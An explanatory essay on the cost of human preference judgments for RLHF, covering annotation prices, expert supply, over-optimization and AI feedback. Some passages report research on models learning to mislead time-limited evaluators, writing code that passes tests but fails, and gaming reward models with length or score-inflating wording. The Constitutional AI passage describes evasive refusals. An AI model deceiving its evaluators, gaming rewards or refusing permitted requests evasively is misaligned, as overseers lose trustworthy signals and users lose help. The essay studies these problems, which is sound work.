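*RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023), which tested whether a language model could replace human evaluators, estimates that one human comparison of two summaries of a Reddit post costs $0.67. This widely used figure is calculated from Google Cloud's list price for simple classification, about 11 cents per 50 words, and an average of 304 words for the post and both summaries. It leaves out the cost of training evaluators and the higher cost of experts. Having GPT-4 judge the same pair twice, once in each order, cost 6 cents.

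Other figures are similar. *HRLAIF* (2024) reports a cost of ¥6.3 (about 90 US cents) per pair for the judgments of three annotators. Lambert estimates that in 2026 one piece of human preference data costs on the order of $1 or more, and sometimes over $10 per prompt, while a judgment from a leading AI model costs less than a cent.

The cost of each comparison also depends on how many responses an evaluator sees at once. If the prompt and each response are 100 words long, reading the prompt and two responses costs 66 cents at Google's rate and yields one comparison. Reading the prompt and nine responses costs $2.20, but ranking the responses yields 36 comparisons, at about 6 cents each. The actual saving is smaller because ranking nine responses takes more thought than reading them, and if the evaluator misunderstands the prompt, all 36 comparisons may be wrong.

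### Experts and vendors

Expert work costs far more. In *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs*, Zhu and Kang estimate that 600 expert annotations for SkyRL-SQL cost about $60,000, or $100 each. That total is 167 times the $360 cost of computing for the model's training run. SkyRL-SQL turns plain-English questions into database queries, so these annotations were training examples rather than comparisons. Zhu and Kang apply the same price to the roughly 140,000 training samples for MiniMax-M1, a reasoning model, and get $14 million, 28 times the cost of computing. They accept that their prices could be ten times too high, which would reduce the ratios to about 17 and 3.

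The ratio of 167 is so large partly because the training run was tiny, costing only $360. Zhu and Kang also estimate that data-labeling companies' revenue in 2024 was about 3.1 times the computing cost of that year's leading models. But the computing cost covers only each model's final training run, while the revenue comes from all of the labeling companies' customers. The ratio for the leading developers alone was probably lower.

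Still, $100 is a realistic price for an hour of an expert's time. Mercor, which supplies professionals to AI developers, says it pays an average of $111 an hour. Dagens PS's *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI*, a Swedish report from September 2026, lists the company's advertised hourly rates as $110 to $250 for doctors and $60 to $150 for lawyers. The industry average is $31, and simple tasks pay $12 to $25. At the rates for simple tasks, 67 cents pays for between 1.6 and 3.4 minutes, enough to read 304 words and choose, but at $111 an hour it pays for only 22 seconds.

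Workers don't always receive the advertised rates. In the same report, some described pay as low as €3 an hour. Developers, however, pay more than the experts earn. Mercor had revenue of $614 million in the first half of 2026 and passes about two-thirds of its revenue to contractors, according to *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026), which summarizes reporting by The Information, a technology news site. At that rate, a developer pays about $167 for an hour of work for which the expert receives $111.

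Developers usually buy comparisons in bulk. Lambert's example of a small contract is about $500,000 over six weeks. If each comparison cost $5, the contract would buy 100,000. A developer that discarded half of the first two weeks' work would keep about 83,000, which raises the cost to $6 each. The developer hopes to see the data improving its model by the fourth or fifth week. If it isn't ready, it may spend the last weeks buying comparisons of responses from a model it has little confidence in. It can't simply save those comparisons for a later model, because comparisons are most useful when the responses come from a close relative of the model being trained. Lambert thinks developers have probably spent millions of dollars on comparisons that never went into a finished model.

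### Finding enough qualified people

Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody, says AI developers want three to four times as many experts as his company can supply. He benefits if experts seem scarce, but Lambert, who buys data, also describes vendors as short of people. One reason may be that many experts do this work in their spare time. El Cronista's *La última jugada del megamillonario más “escuchado” por Milei* describes a hospital doctor who works 50 to 60 hours a week on night shifts and about 10 more for Mercor on her days off.

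Mercor says it pays out more than $4 million a day. At $111 an hour, that is about 36,000 hours of work a day across all its customers. Much of this work is something other than comparing responses, such as writing questions meant to be too hard for the models.

Developers can recruit more expert graders by spending more. Handshake, which began as a job site for college graduates, now supplies lawyers, doctors and people with PhDs to grade AI answers. The Information's *Handshake, Mercor Revenue Surges on Demand for Human Contractors to Train AI* reported in 2026 that the company's annualized revenue from AI training had risen to nearly $1 billion, from $550 million in January. But this recruiting doesn't increase the total number of doctors, and those who grade answers in the evening have less time for patients or sleep.

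Judging also takes more skill as models improve. Bogdan Grechuk, a mathematician at the University of Leicester, writes problems for Surge AI, another vendor. According to Dagens PS, he chooses problems he is convinced no model will solve for two years, then sees the latest ChatGPT answer them in half an hour. Fewer people can find the mistakes in such a model's mathematics than in its predecessors', and those who can are expensive.

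### Longer tasks take longer to check

A person comparing two short answers can read both in a minute or two. Models now also write whole programs and research reports, which take much longer to check. Suppose a task would take a skilled person 16 hours, and an expert who charges $100 an hour can check the result in a tenth of that time. Checking one output costs $160, so a comparison of two costs $320. The table makes the same assumptions for other tasks.

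| Time a person would need for the task | Time to compare two outputs | Cost of a comparison | Comparisons for $500,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 2 minutes | $3.33 | 150,000 |
| 1 hour | 12 minutes | $20 | 25,000 |
| 16 hours | 3.2 hours | $320 | about 1,560 |
| 40 hours | 8 hours | $800 | 625 |

In 2017, contractors working for Christiano and colleagues needed three to five seconds to compare two clips of a simulated robot. Mercor pays for 36,000 hours of work each day. If all those hours were spent comparing 16-hour outputs, they would yield about 11,000 comparisons a day.

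The tenth is only an assumption, and the real share varies a lot. If one of two programs crashes as soon as it starts, the evaluator can choose the other within a minute. A security flaw, however, may take longer to find than the program took to write. A developer can lower the cost by having a model help the evaluator. But unless that share falls as tasks get longer, the cost of checking grows in proportion to the length of the task.

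Developers can also control the cost by limiting the time for each judgment. A freelance communications expert who worked for a leading AI developer through a vendor told bianet (*Humans in the machine*, October 2026) that the client sharply cut the time for each task and withheld pay for work that ran over. This is one person's account, but anyone paid on those terms has a reason to stop checking when time runs out, even if they haven't finished.

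### What people miss under a time limit

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested how well people judge under such limits. In one task, 35 evaluators had three minutes to decide which of two answers to a question about a long passage was correct, after reading a model's argument for one of them. In the other, ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked, and could run their own tests. The evaluators judged output from each model before and after reinforcement learning. Wen and colleagues tried two reward models for the reading task.

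| Test | All judgments that were wrong, before → after | Wrong outputs that people accepted, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model trained for the task | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, reward model trained on Chatbot Arena votes | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Reinforcement learning barely improved the models' accuracy, but evaluators approved the models' output 6 to 14 percentage points more often. In the first reading test, people did worse than if they had guessed. Asking more people wouldn't have helped, because if nine people each have a 58.5% chance of being wrong on a question, and err independently, the majority will be wrong about 70% of the time.

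The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or roughly 3,700 words, which take most people about 15 minutes to read. The evaluators used their full three-minute limit, which was only enough time to read about a fifth of a passage. In the programming task, a model was rewarded for passing the two simplest tests for each problem, because a pilot study had shown that people mostly write simple tests. After training, it wrote some programs that passed every test the evaluators came up with but still didn't work.

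Chandna, Fluri and Carroll have since seriously challenged the paper in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They examined the paper's code and found that it cut the reading passages very short during training. In 86% to 88% of the examples, the model didn't have enough of the story to work out the answer. The reward model received none of the story. A model trained this way has little chance to learn which answers are right, but it can still learn to sound convincing.

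Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the Chatbot Arena reward model. They gave both models the full story, used a newer language model and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and there was no longer any sign that the model was raising its reward at the expense of correct answers. When they cut the stories again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance, and the reward still didn't rise at the expense of accuracy. The original result may therefore have depended on the older model as well as on the missing text. They re-ran only one of the three setups and didn't repeat the tests with people. They accept that training on human feedback can reward misleading answers.

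The rebuttal greatly weakens the claim that standard RLHF makes models more misleading, but it weakens the evidence on timed judgments less. People were wrong in 31% to 43% of cases before any reinforcement learning. They also accepted most of the wrong answers from models that had usually been trained without the part of the story needed to answer. Better-trained models may mislead people less often, but three minutes is still too short to check a long passage. The correct answers in the reading test came from groups of three to five people with no time limit, and Wen and colleagues say untimed experts cost too much for large-scale training.

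### What experts miss

Paying for experts doesn't guarantee reliable judgments either. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewed an AI system's ratings of teaching videos after researchers had planted errors in some of the ratings. The experts rejected 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the correct ratings.

The same expert's objections become less informative as a model improves. Suppose 100 of 1,000 ratings are wrong. At these rates, an expert would reject 44 wrong ratings and 90 correct ones, so about a third of the rejections would be justified. If only 10 of the 1,000 were wrong, the expert would reject about 4 wrong ratings and 99 correct ones, so only about 4% of the rejections would be justified. Adding a second expert working independently would raise the share of wrong ratings rejected by at least one expert to 69%, but it would also double the cost and raise the share of correct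 ratings rejected to 19%.

Evaluators may also judge an answer by how it looks. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) found that they relied heavily on length, formality and the number of citations, and over time came to accept speculative content as good enough. Such a judgment costs as much as a careful one and looks the same in the data.

### The price of representing ten groups

Measuring the views of several groups multiplies these costs. To measure how a group splits between two responses to within 5 percentage points, a developer needs judgments from about 385 of its members, even if it can recruit them at random. Ten groups would require about 3,850 judgments per prompt, or about $2,600 at $0.67 each. InstructGPT's evaluators ranked responses to about 33,000 prompts, and measuring ten groups' views on all of them would cost about $85 million. In practice, researchers settle for much less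 precision. For example, Zhang and colleagues collected at least ten people's judgments on some prompts in Community Alignment, but a sample of ten measures the split in an evenly divided group only to within about 31 percentage points.

A reward model pools information across prompts, but the $85 million figure is based on the assumption that an answer about one prompt gives no information about any other. Suppose the 33,000 prompts fall into 86 equally common kinds, and each group's members split the same way on every prompt of the same kind. If the developer collects one judgment per group on each prompt, it gets about 384 judgments per group for each kind. That gives nearly the same precision with 330,000 judgments, which cost about $221,000.

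Pooling is the main reason RLHF is affordable, but it blends groups together if the comparisons are anonymous, and it hides exceptions. A religious minority may agree with everyone else about recipes except those containing pork or alcohol, and a model that treats all recipes alike will miss the difference. A developer could pay for precise measurement only on prompts where it expects groups to disagree. If 0.8% of the 33,000 prompts asked for a moral judgment, as in InstructGPT's tests, measuring ten groups' views on those 264 prompts would cost about $680,000.

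Costs also multiply when judges must be both skilled and representative. Suppose a developer wants to know how doctors from ten religious groups would answer a question about ending life support. Asking 385 doctors from each group requires 3,850 judgments. If each judgment takes ten minutes of an expert's time at $167 an hour, the total is about $107,000 for one prompt. Some of the groups may not have 385 doctors with the right specialty.

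### The claim that no method can do it all

Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2025), in *The Complexity of Perfect AI Alignment*, argue that the problem goes deeper than price. They claim that no RLHF system can have all of these properties at once, and call the conflict the "alignment trilemma":

- Representativeness: the system's estimate of how much people value its policy is within ε of the true average for the population.
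- Tractability: the number of judgments and the amount of computing grow no faster than a polynomial, such as the square or cube of the problem's size.
- Robustness: when circumstances change, for example through unusual inputs or corrupted data, the average value stays above a set minimum with a probability of at least 1 − δ.

Sahoo and colleagues start their complexity argument by requiring a policy to serve the whole population well even in the worst case. If a situation has d features that can each be present or absent, there are 2^d possible situations, or about 10^15 with 50 features. They claim that for ε below 0.01 and δ below 0.001, the number of operations must grow at least in proportion to 2^d. They also say that true global representation needs 10 million to 100 million samples.

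This follows only if learning about one situation barely helps a system with the others. The $85 million figure depends on the same assumption, applied to 33,000 prompts instead of 10^15 situations. Real preferences have more structure. InstructGPT's reward models, for example, predicted the choices of evaluators they hadn't learned from about 70% of the time. If preferences could vary arbitrarily from one prompt to the next, reward models would be of little use on prompts that evaluators hadn't judged.

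The definitions also require less than the argument assumes. If values range from 0 to 1, about 9,600 random people are enough to estimate an average to within 0.01, however large the population is. The definition of robustness concerns the probability of failure, not the worst case. If a policy passes about 3,000 random tests without failing, a developer can be 95% confident that it fails less than 0.1% of the time. Asking 9,600 people about each of the 3,000 tests would take 29 million judgments, or about $19 million at $0.67 each. That cost is within the range Sahoo and colleagues give, but it doesn't double with every added feature. It covers only checking a finished policy, and finding one that passes could be harder. Random tests also give little protection against an attacker who searches for a situation where the policy fails.

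Some of the paper's other details are doubtful too. Its definition of representativeness uses an average, so a policy that 90% of people love and 10% hate can satisfy it perfectly. In one formula, the cost rises in proportion to the population, while another formula divides by n. If n is the population size, as it is elsewhere in the paper, the second formula implies that the cost falls as the population grows.

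The paper also describes current training inaccurately in places. Sahoo and colleagues say that developers collect 1,000 to 10,000 comparisons, but OpenAI's dataset of summary comparisons has 92,000, and Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness datasets have more than 40,000 each, according to *RLAIF vs. RLHF*. InstructGPT's rankings contained at least 200,000 pairs. The paper uses the same symbol for the number of evaluators and the number of comparisons, which may have caused the confusion. Its figure of about 1,000 evaluators is far higher than InstructGPT's 40, so the complaint that a few similar people judge for everyone still holds for InstructGPT.

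Sahoo and colleagues say they prove the trilemma, but in their limitations section they describe their arguments as "complexity sketches" that may overstate the resources needed in particular settings. They offer no measurements of where existing models stand. They recommend protecting a core set of values and testing the model in perhaps 100 realistic scenarios instead of every possible one. Measuring ten groups' views to within 5 points in each of 100 scenarios would take 385,000 judgments. If each scenario were as quick to judge as a pair of Reddit summaries, that would cost about $258,000, roughly half the price of Lambert's small contract.

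## How far a fixed number of judgments carries

Even a large budget pays for judgments of only a tiny share of what a popular assistant writes. OpenAI cited 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026. If each of them got one 300-word response a week, reading every response once at 240 words a minute would take 25 million hours a week, which is full-time work for 625,000 people. The real number of responses is surely higher, since many people use an assistant every day. Even at one response per user per week, users would receive about 62 billion responses a year. A developer that bought a million comparisons a year would have one for every 62,000 responses.

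Coverage, the share of a model's outputs that any person has judged, is therefore close to zero. This is the wrong test of RLHF, because the reward model exists to score responses that nobody has read. The number of judgments has to grow with the novelty of what the model is asked and what it writes, rather than with the volume. If another hundred million people ask for pancake recipes, the developer needs no new judgments about pancake recipes. But the old judgments may not apply if the assistant starts drafting wills, or answering recipe questions in a style that no evaluator has seen.

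### What has to carry over

For a reward model to keep predicting people's judgments, later requests and responses have to resemble those in the original comparisons, and people's preferences have to stay roughly the same. A developer can check all of this by collecting fresh comparisons and counting how often the reward model predicts them correctly.

A harder condition is that training must not exploit the reward model's mistakes. A response can score highly because it is good or because the reward model overrates it, and training reinforces it either way. Suppose that true quality and the reward model's error both have a standard deviation of 1 and are unrelated. A response that scores 3 points above average is then, on average, only 1.5 points better in true quality, and the other 1.5 points are error. In general, the real share of the gain is the variance of true quality divided by the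 sum of the two variances (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*). If more comparisons cut the error variance to a quarter, the real gain for the same score rises to 2.4 points.

Random error of this kind wastes effort, but it doesn't make the model worse, because a higher score still means a better response on average. Quality falls when a feature the reward model relies on stops predicting which response is better. Suppose the longer response in a pair was usually more informative, so the reward model learned to favor length. Length may be a good guide between 100 and 300 words, but training can push the policy to 2,000 words, where extra length only annoys people and the score keeps rising. Gao and colleagues had seen optimized models write very long answers where people would have preferred short ones.

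### When the score rises and quality falls

Measuring this over-optimization takes many judgments, because someone has to assess the policy repeatedly during training. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI avoided the expense by replacing the people with a model. They used InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model as the "gold" standard, and in each of 100,000 pairs of responses they labeled the one it scored higher as the better one. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models on 90,000 of these labels, optimized policies against the proxies, and scored the results with the gold model.

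They optimized in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other was best-of-n sampling, in which the policy writes n responses and the proxy picks the one to keep. In both cases the gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score went on rising. If d is the square root of the KL divergence between the optimized policy and its starting point, the gold score's gain follows

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

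Here α describes how quickly quality improves at first, and β describes how strongly over-optimization counteracts that improvement. (This β is not the strength of the KL penalty.) Both α and β depend on the method, the size of the proxy, and how much data the proxy learned from.

With best-of-n, quality peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. If α were 1 and β were 0.25, values invented for illustration, the peak would come at d = 2, a KL divergence of 4, which means choosing among about 150 responses. The gain would be gone at d = 4, a KL divergence of 16, which means choosing among about 24 million. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 responses, then tested it on up to 60,000, and it held.

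More comparisons raised the gold score and reduced over-optimization. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Training on the same comparisons four times made no difference to the gold score, while using four times as many comparisons improved it substantially. In these experiments, the KL penalty worked like stopping training early and didn't raise the best gold score a policy could reach, although the researchers warn that this could depend on their settings.

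The gold model makes the experiment possible but limits what the results show about people. Gao and colleagues point out that evaluators may choose a response that only appears to be what they want. The policy can exploit that weakness too, but the experiment can't measure this because it treats the gold model's labels as the truth.

Over-optimization also occurs in methods that drop the separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same pattern in DPO and similar methods, using GPT-4's preferences to measure quality. The reinforcement-learning formula fitted the results well, with half the error of a simple quadratic curve. Penalizing length didn't stop over-optimization and may have made it worse.

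In a larger experiment at ByteDance, described in *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave the policy 5 million new prompts to practice on, in addition to the original million, but added no new human comparisons. The policy did no better than before. Its test scores peaked after about 3,500 training steps and then declined.

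The reward scores did not reflect this. On about 90% of the new prompts, the reward model scored the policy's response above a reference answer that was supposed to be the correct or best one available. The researchers read the high-scoring responses and found that many were worse than the references and contained wording patterns that inflated the score. These problems were more common and severe at higher scores. Shen and colleagues got better results by keeping only the lowest-scoring tenth of the new prompts and by starting the training with coding and mathematics, where the reward could be based on tests or known answers.

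### Comparisons that go stale

A comparison can lose its value even if the evaluator would still make the same choice. Suppose an early model often gets percentages wrong, and evaluators choose its correct answers over its incorrect ones. A year later the model never makes that mistake. The old comparisons are still right, but they don't help choose between two correct answers when one explains the method more clearly.

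Developers therefore collect comparisons repeatedly, each time using responses from a recent version of the model. Lambert calls such data on-policy, loosely meaning that it comes from the current family of models. This data works better because writing style varies from model to model. In its 2022 work, Anthropic updated its reward model and policy about once a week with fresh comparisons. Meta collected comparisons for Llama 2 in 14 successive batches, by Lambert's count.

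The formula for reinforcement learning gives a rough idea of how much this helps. Suppose a developer covers the distance d in k equal rounds and trains a new reward model before each one. Each round covers d/k and improves the gold score by (d/k)(α − β log(d/k)). Adding up the k rounds gives

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d + \beta \log k)$$

so the rounds add βd log k to the result. Going from one round to two adds as much as going from two to four, or from four to eight. Each doubling brings the same improvement but takes twice as many rounds as the one before.

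Gao and colleagues derived this without testing it. They assumed that every round starts with an equally good reward model, which is generous if the total number of comparisons is fixed. A developer with 100,000 comparisons could use 10,000 in each of ten rounds. With a hundred rounds, it would have only 1,000 for each, fewer than the reward models in their experiments needed to learn anything. It could also reuse earlier comparisons, but those are becoming outdated. The formula also fails when rounds become very short, and Gao and colleagues don't know how short.

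### What more judgments buy

In *Does RLHF Scale?*, Hou, Du and colleagues (2024) trained more than 20 models with between 9 billion and 200 billion parameters. Their often-cited finding that RLHF benefits little from more data concerns the prompts used to train the policy, not new human judgments. They had more than 200,000 of these prompts. The policy's reward rose steadily as it worked through them, while its results on mathematics and coding tests improved quickly and then barely changed.

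More data did help the reward model. In a separate experiment, Hou and colleagues trained reward models on 5 to 40 solutions to each of 11,000 mathematics questions, then had each model choose the best of several answers to new questions. The choices improved with more questions and with more solutions per question, but adding questions worked better for the same total number of solutions. With 55,000 solutions, for example, 5 for each of 11,000 questions train a better reward model than 40 for each of 1,375. This is consistent with novelty mattering more than volume. However, the labels recorded whether a solution was correct, so the result may not apply to matters of taste.

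Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, cite the same study as evidence that much more preference data brings insignificant gains. Hou and colleagues, however, advise collecting as large and varied a dataset as possible for the reward model, and a moderate number of good prompts for the policy.

Better models also gain less from the same judgments. When Hou and colleagues trained policies with the same 32-billion-parameter reward model, the average gain on reasoning tests fell from 4.4% for a policy with 9 billion parameters to 1.9% for one with 200 billion. Gao and colleagues had also found that a larger policy gained less, probably because it started out better.

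Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, tried to find a formula for the return on comparisons themselves. They imagine that the quality of responses follows a bell curve and that a policy has to pick a good one. With M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K, they prove that the average gain in quality can't be much more than

$$\sigma \sqrt{2\,\min\{K,\ \log(pM)\}}$$

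where σ is the spread of quality and p is the share of all responses that could answer a given prompt. The smaller of the two terms sets the limit. If the developer has few comparisons, letting the policy move further achieves nothing and risks over-optimization. If the policy has to stay close to its starting point, extra comparisons are wasted.

The logarithm comes from the bell curve. The best of 10 random draws is on average about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 100 is 2.5 above, and the best of 1,000 is 3.2 above. Each tenfold increase adds less than the last. The number of comparisons matters here because it determines how many responses the policy can make an informed choice among. If the gain were exactly proportional to the square root of log M, it would take a trillion comparisons to double the gain from 1,000.

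To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues had a 70-billion-parameter reward model label up to 300,000 pairs. They trained smaller reward models on between 600 pairs and the full set, then used these to choose among up to 8,192 responses to new prompts. For the smallest reward model, the square root of log M explained 99.2% of the variation in the best gain, compared with 57% for a straight line in M. Plain log M explained 99.0%, and if gains followed it, doubling the gain from 1,000 comparisons would take a million. The square root fit better in the tests on larger reward models. Returns diminish steeply in this setting, but the two curves are hard to tell apart over the range tested, and a developer's budget depends heavily on which one is right.

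The theory also leaves out most of the generalization that makes reward models useful. It treats the quality of every response as independent, so a comparison gives information only about the two responses in it. It generalizes across prompts only when the same response suits several of them. A real reward model can learn from a pair of tax answers that people dislike jargon, then apply this to answers about insurance. The formula may therefore fit the experiment for reasons that have little to do with the proof. Aouad and colleagues also didn't train any policies or use human labels, and they fixed all the pairs before seeing any of the choices. Their limit doesn't apply to a developer who uses early choices to decide which pairs to compare next.

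### Choosing which comparisons to make

Asghari and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested how much a developer gains by asking better questions. They compared four ways of collecting choices, starting with a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model and 200,000 training prompts.

| Method | Who writes the responses | When the models learn |
|---|---|---|
| Offline | The starting model | After all the choices are in |
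| Periodic | The latest retrained model | After every 25,600 choices, from scratch |
| Online | The current model | After every 64 choices |
| Information-directed | The current model, with pairs picked for informativeness | After every 64 choices |

Online updating deals with staleness, because the model whose responses are being compared is never more than 64 choices old. Earlier attempts at online updating tended to improve for a while and then collapse. Asghari and colleagues prevented this, without slowing the learning down, with what they call an affirmative nudge. Their training signal for a response is the predicted chance that it beats its rival, minus one half, so training makes likely winners more probable and likely losers less probable. The nudge adds a small positive number to every signal.

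The last method also estimates how uncertain the reward model's predictions are. It adds 100 small networks to the reward model, all trained on the same choices but starting from different random values. Their predictions converge where the data settle a question, so disagreement among them indicates uncertainty. For every prompt, the policy writes 16 responses, which make 120 possible pairs, and the evaluator gets the pair on which the networks' predictions vary most.

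Choosing pairs on which the networks' predictions vary most is better than choosing pairs that seem evenly matched. Suppose all 100 networks predict that response A has a 50% chance of beating B. The average is 50% and the variance is zero, so an evaluator's choice between them would probably add little. If half the networks predict 90% and the other half 10%, the average is still 50%, but the variance is 0.16 and the evaluator's choice will count against half of the networks. For a prompt asking whether a remark about drinking water was positive or negative, the most informative pair was "positive" and "Neutral", and the least informative was "Positive" and "Positive sentiment".

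With fewer than 20,000 choices, this method matched offline training on 200,000. For a developer that already refreshes its comparisons, the advantage is probably less than tenfold, because periodic retraining also did much better than offline training.

The paper's more striking claim, that the new method would achieve with a million choices what offline training would need a billion to match, is an extrapolation. Asghari and colleagues fitted a curve with two adjustable numbers to each method's results and extended both curves. A billion choices is 5,000 times as many as they had prompts for. Under their formula, the number of offline choices needed to match the new method grows as a power of the number the new method uses. A tenfold gain at 20,000 choices and a thousandfold gain at a million imply a power of about 2.2. If the power were 1.5, the gain at a million would be about 70-fold.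 The extrapolation also depends on both methods eventually winning every comparison with the starting model. If offline training levels off before that, no number of choices would let it catch up, and the ratio would be meaningless.

In the experiment, a reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback made every choice in place of human raters. Its choices were somewhat random, following the Bradley–Terry formula, but they all reflected a single set of preferences. The experiment also used this reward model to judge which policy was better, so a policy that learned to exploit the reward model's quirks would have looked like an improvement.

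The experiment also had only one evaluator, so it couldn't show what happens when people disagree. Suppose half the pool prefers a blunt answer to a medical question and half prefers a gentle one. After enough choices, all 100 networks would predict 50%, and the method would stop requesting choices because more of them wouldn't improve its estimate of the average. It would stop without identifying who preferred which answer. Since the choice of comparisons can change the winner in a divided pool, the algorithm would also have some influence over whose preferences prevail.

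Using the method with people would require organizing their work differently. Twenty thousand choices in groups of 64 would give about 310 updates, which would take six years with the weekly deliveries Lambert describes. If 64 evaluators worked at the same time and took two minutes per comparison, the judging would take about ten hours, but all 64 would have to be available while the model trained. Informative pairs may also take longer to judge, since they are less likely to have an obvious winner.

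A method meant to pick informative questions can also pick uninformative ones. Li and Yan (2025), in *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, examine algorithms that favor responses whose quality is uncertain. In their example, A is the best of three responses, and B and C are equally poor. If an algorithm has too little data on how B and C compare with A, it may generate B and C more often and then ask people to compare B with C, which reveals nothing about A. One such algorithm has at least a 16% chance of staying well short of the best policy for a number of rounds that grows exponentially as the KL penalty weakens. With rewards between 0 and 1 and a penalty strength of 0.1, that is about 11,000 rounds.

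Li and Yan's example has no prompts and no generalization between responses, so it shows that the failure is possible but not how common it is. DeepMind's method avoids this mistake by measuring uncertainty about the pair it actually sends to the evaluator. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, in effect measure novelty directly. They represent each pair of responses by a list of numbers taken from the language model's internal state, track which kinds of difference past comparisons have covered, and encourage the policy to explore the kinds they haven't.

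### When people have to review more

Better questions reduce the number of judgments a developer needs, but someone still has to make each one carefully. Software companies provide some evidence of what people do when the amount to review grows faster than the number of reviewers. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) followed a company that had told its programmers to double their output with AI. They submit changes as pull requests, which colleagues can read and comment on before the changes go in. AI came to write about 90% of these pull requests. Their number rose to 3.1 times its level in early 2025, while the number of reviewers rose to 1.5 times its earlier level, so the load on each reviewer doubled.

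Silent approvals, in which a reviewer accepts a change without commenting, also roughly doubled. The company kept up mainly by letting work bypass human review, with automated review taking over part of it. The share of pull requests that were merged barely changed. Reversals per developer rose 1.4-fold, less than the 1.8-fold rise in all pull requests, so there was no obvious drop in quality. But people reverse a change only after they notice a problem, and a silent approval can mean either that the reviewer found nothing wrong or that they hardly looked.

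Other organizations have responded in different ways. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined 224 organizations that develop AI or run AI projects. About 80% of pull requests without detectable AI use had a review by another person, and that rate held steady from early 2024. The rate for AI-written pull requests was typically 8 percentage points lower, but the gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the results by contributor. Review declined much more among "fleet operators", presumably people who run many AI agents at once. Their rate fell from about 50% to below 30%, or to 40% in projects active throughout.

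RLHF has an advantage over code review because the developer training an assistant decides how many comparisons to buy, and evaluators needn't read any more when the assistant's users double. In code review, any change can break the program, so reviewers should check every one, and twice as many changes mean twice as much to review. RLHF evaluators can still become overloaded if responses get longer or the developer wants more judgments from the same people. A careless comparison can then have wider effects than approving one bad code change, because it helps train a reward model that will score millions of responses.

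## What replaces human judgments

When careful human judgments run short, a developer can have a model judge in people's place, send people only the items that are hard for a model to judge, help people judge faster, or base rewards on what a program can check. Each option adds capacity but also changes whose values reach the model being trained.

### Judging by written principles

The most direct substitute is AI feedback, in which a model makes the comparisons. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic used it to train a harmless assistant without human labels about harm. They wrote 16 principles, which they called a constitution, and a model applied them in two stages.

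In the first stage, a model trained only to be helpful answered requests designed to draw out harmful replies. When asked for help hacking into a neighbor's wifi, for example, it recommended an app. The researchers then had it criticize and rewrite its answer four times, each time according to a randomly chosen principle. A pretrained model learned to imitate the rewritten answers.

In the second stage, that model wrote two responses to each request, and a feedback model compared them according to one of the principles, such as which response "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say". The feedback model gave each response a probability of being the better one. If response A got 70%, the reward model was trained to predict 70%, whereas a human evaluator's single pick counts as 100%. Training on these probabilities worked much better than rounding them to 0 or 1.

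When the feedback model reasoned in writing first, however, it almost always gave one response a probability near 100%. Bai and colleagues therefore limited its probabilities to between 40% and 60%. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a 99% preference corresponds to a score gap of 4.6, and a 60% preference to a gap of only 0.4. Without the limit, the policy learned to give more extreme responses.

The feedback model supplied 182,831 comparisons. At an estimated 67 cents per simple human comparison, having people make them would have cost about $122,000. The reward model still learned what was helpful from people, who made another 135,296 comparisons.

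Evaluators found the new assistant significantly less harmful than one trained on human judgments of harm, but their instructions favored the new assistant. Anthropic's contractors had previously rewarded evasive replies, such as "I can't answer that", and the older assistant was trained on those judgments. For this test, Bai and colleagues told evaluators to prefer responses that explained their objections. Part of the improvement may therefore come from changing what counted as a good response rather than from replacing the human judges.

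Written principles make the goal easier to change. When training went on too long, the model became too harsh and started telling people they were "valid, valued, and cared for". Bai and colleagues reworded some principles to discourage overreaction, which seemed to help. With human evaluators, they would have had to pay for new comparisons.

The principles reflect the values of the people who wrote them, and Bai and colleagues say they chose theirs in a fairly ad hoc way for research. The feedback model's values matter too, because it has to judge what a wise and ethical person would say, and its interpretation matters more when the principles are less specific. Anthropic's *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* (2023) tested a single principle, roughly "do what's best for humanity", which leaves the feedback model to decide nearly every disputed case.

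### A model in the evaluator's place

A model can also judge without a constitution, by answering the same question a human evaluator would. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Google researchers had the company's PaLM 2 model label comparisons that people had already labeled. They trained some policies on the AI labels and others on the human labels, and people judged the policies' outputs.

| Result | Trained on AI feedback | Trained on human feedback |
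|---|---|---|
| Summaries preferred to the starting model's | 71% | 73% |
| Helpful replies preferred to the starting model's | 63% | 64% |
| Replies rated harmless | 88% | 76% |

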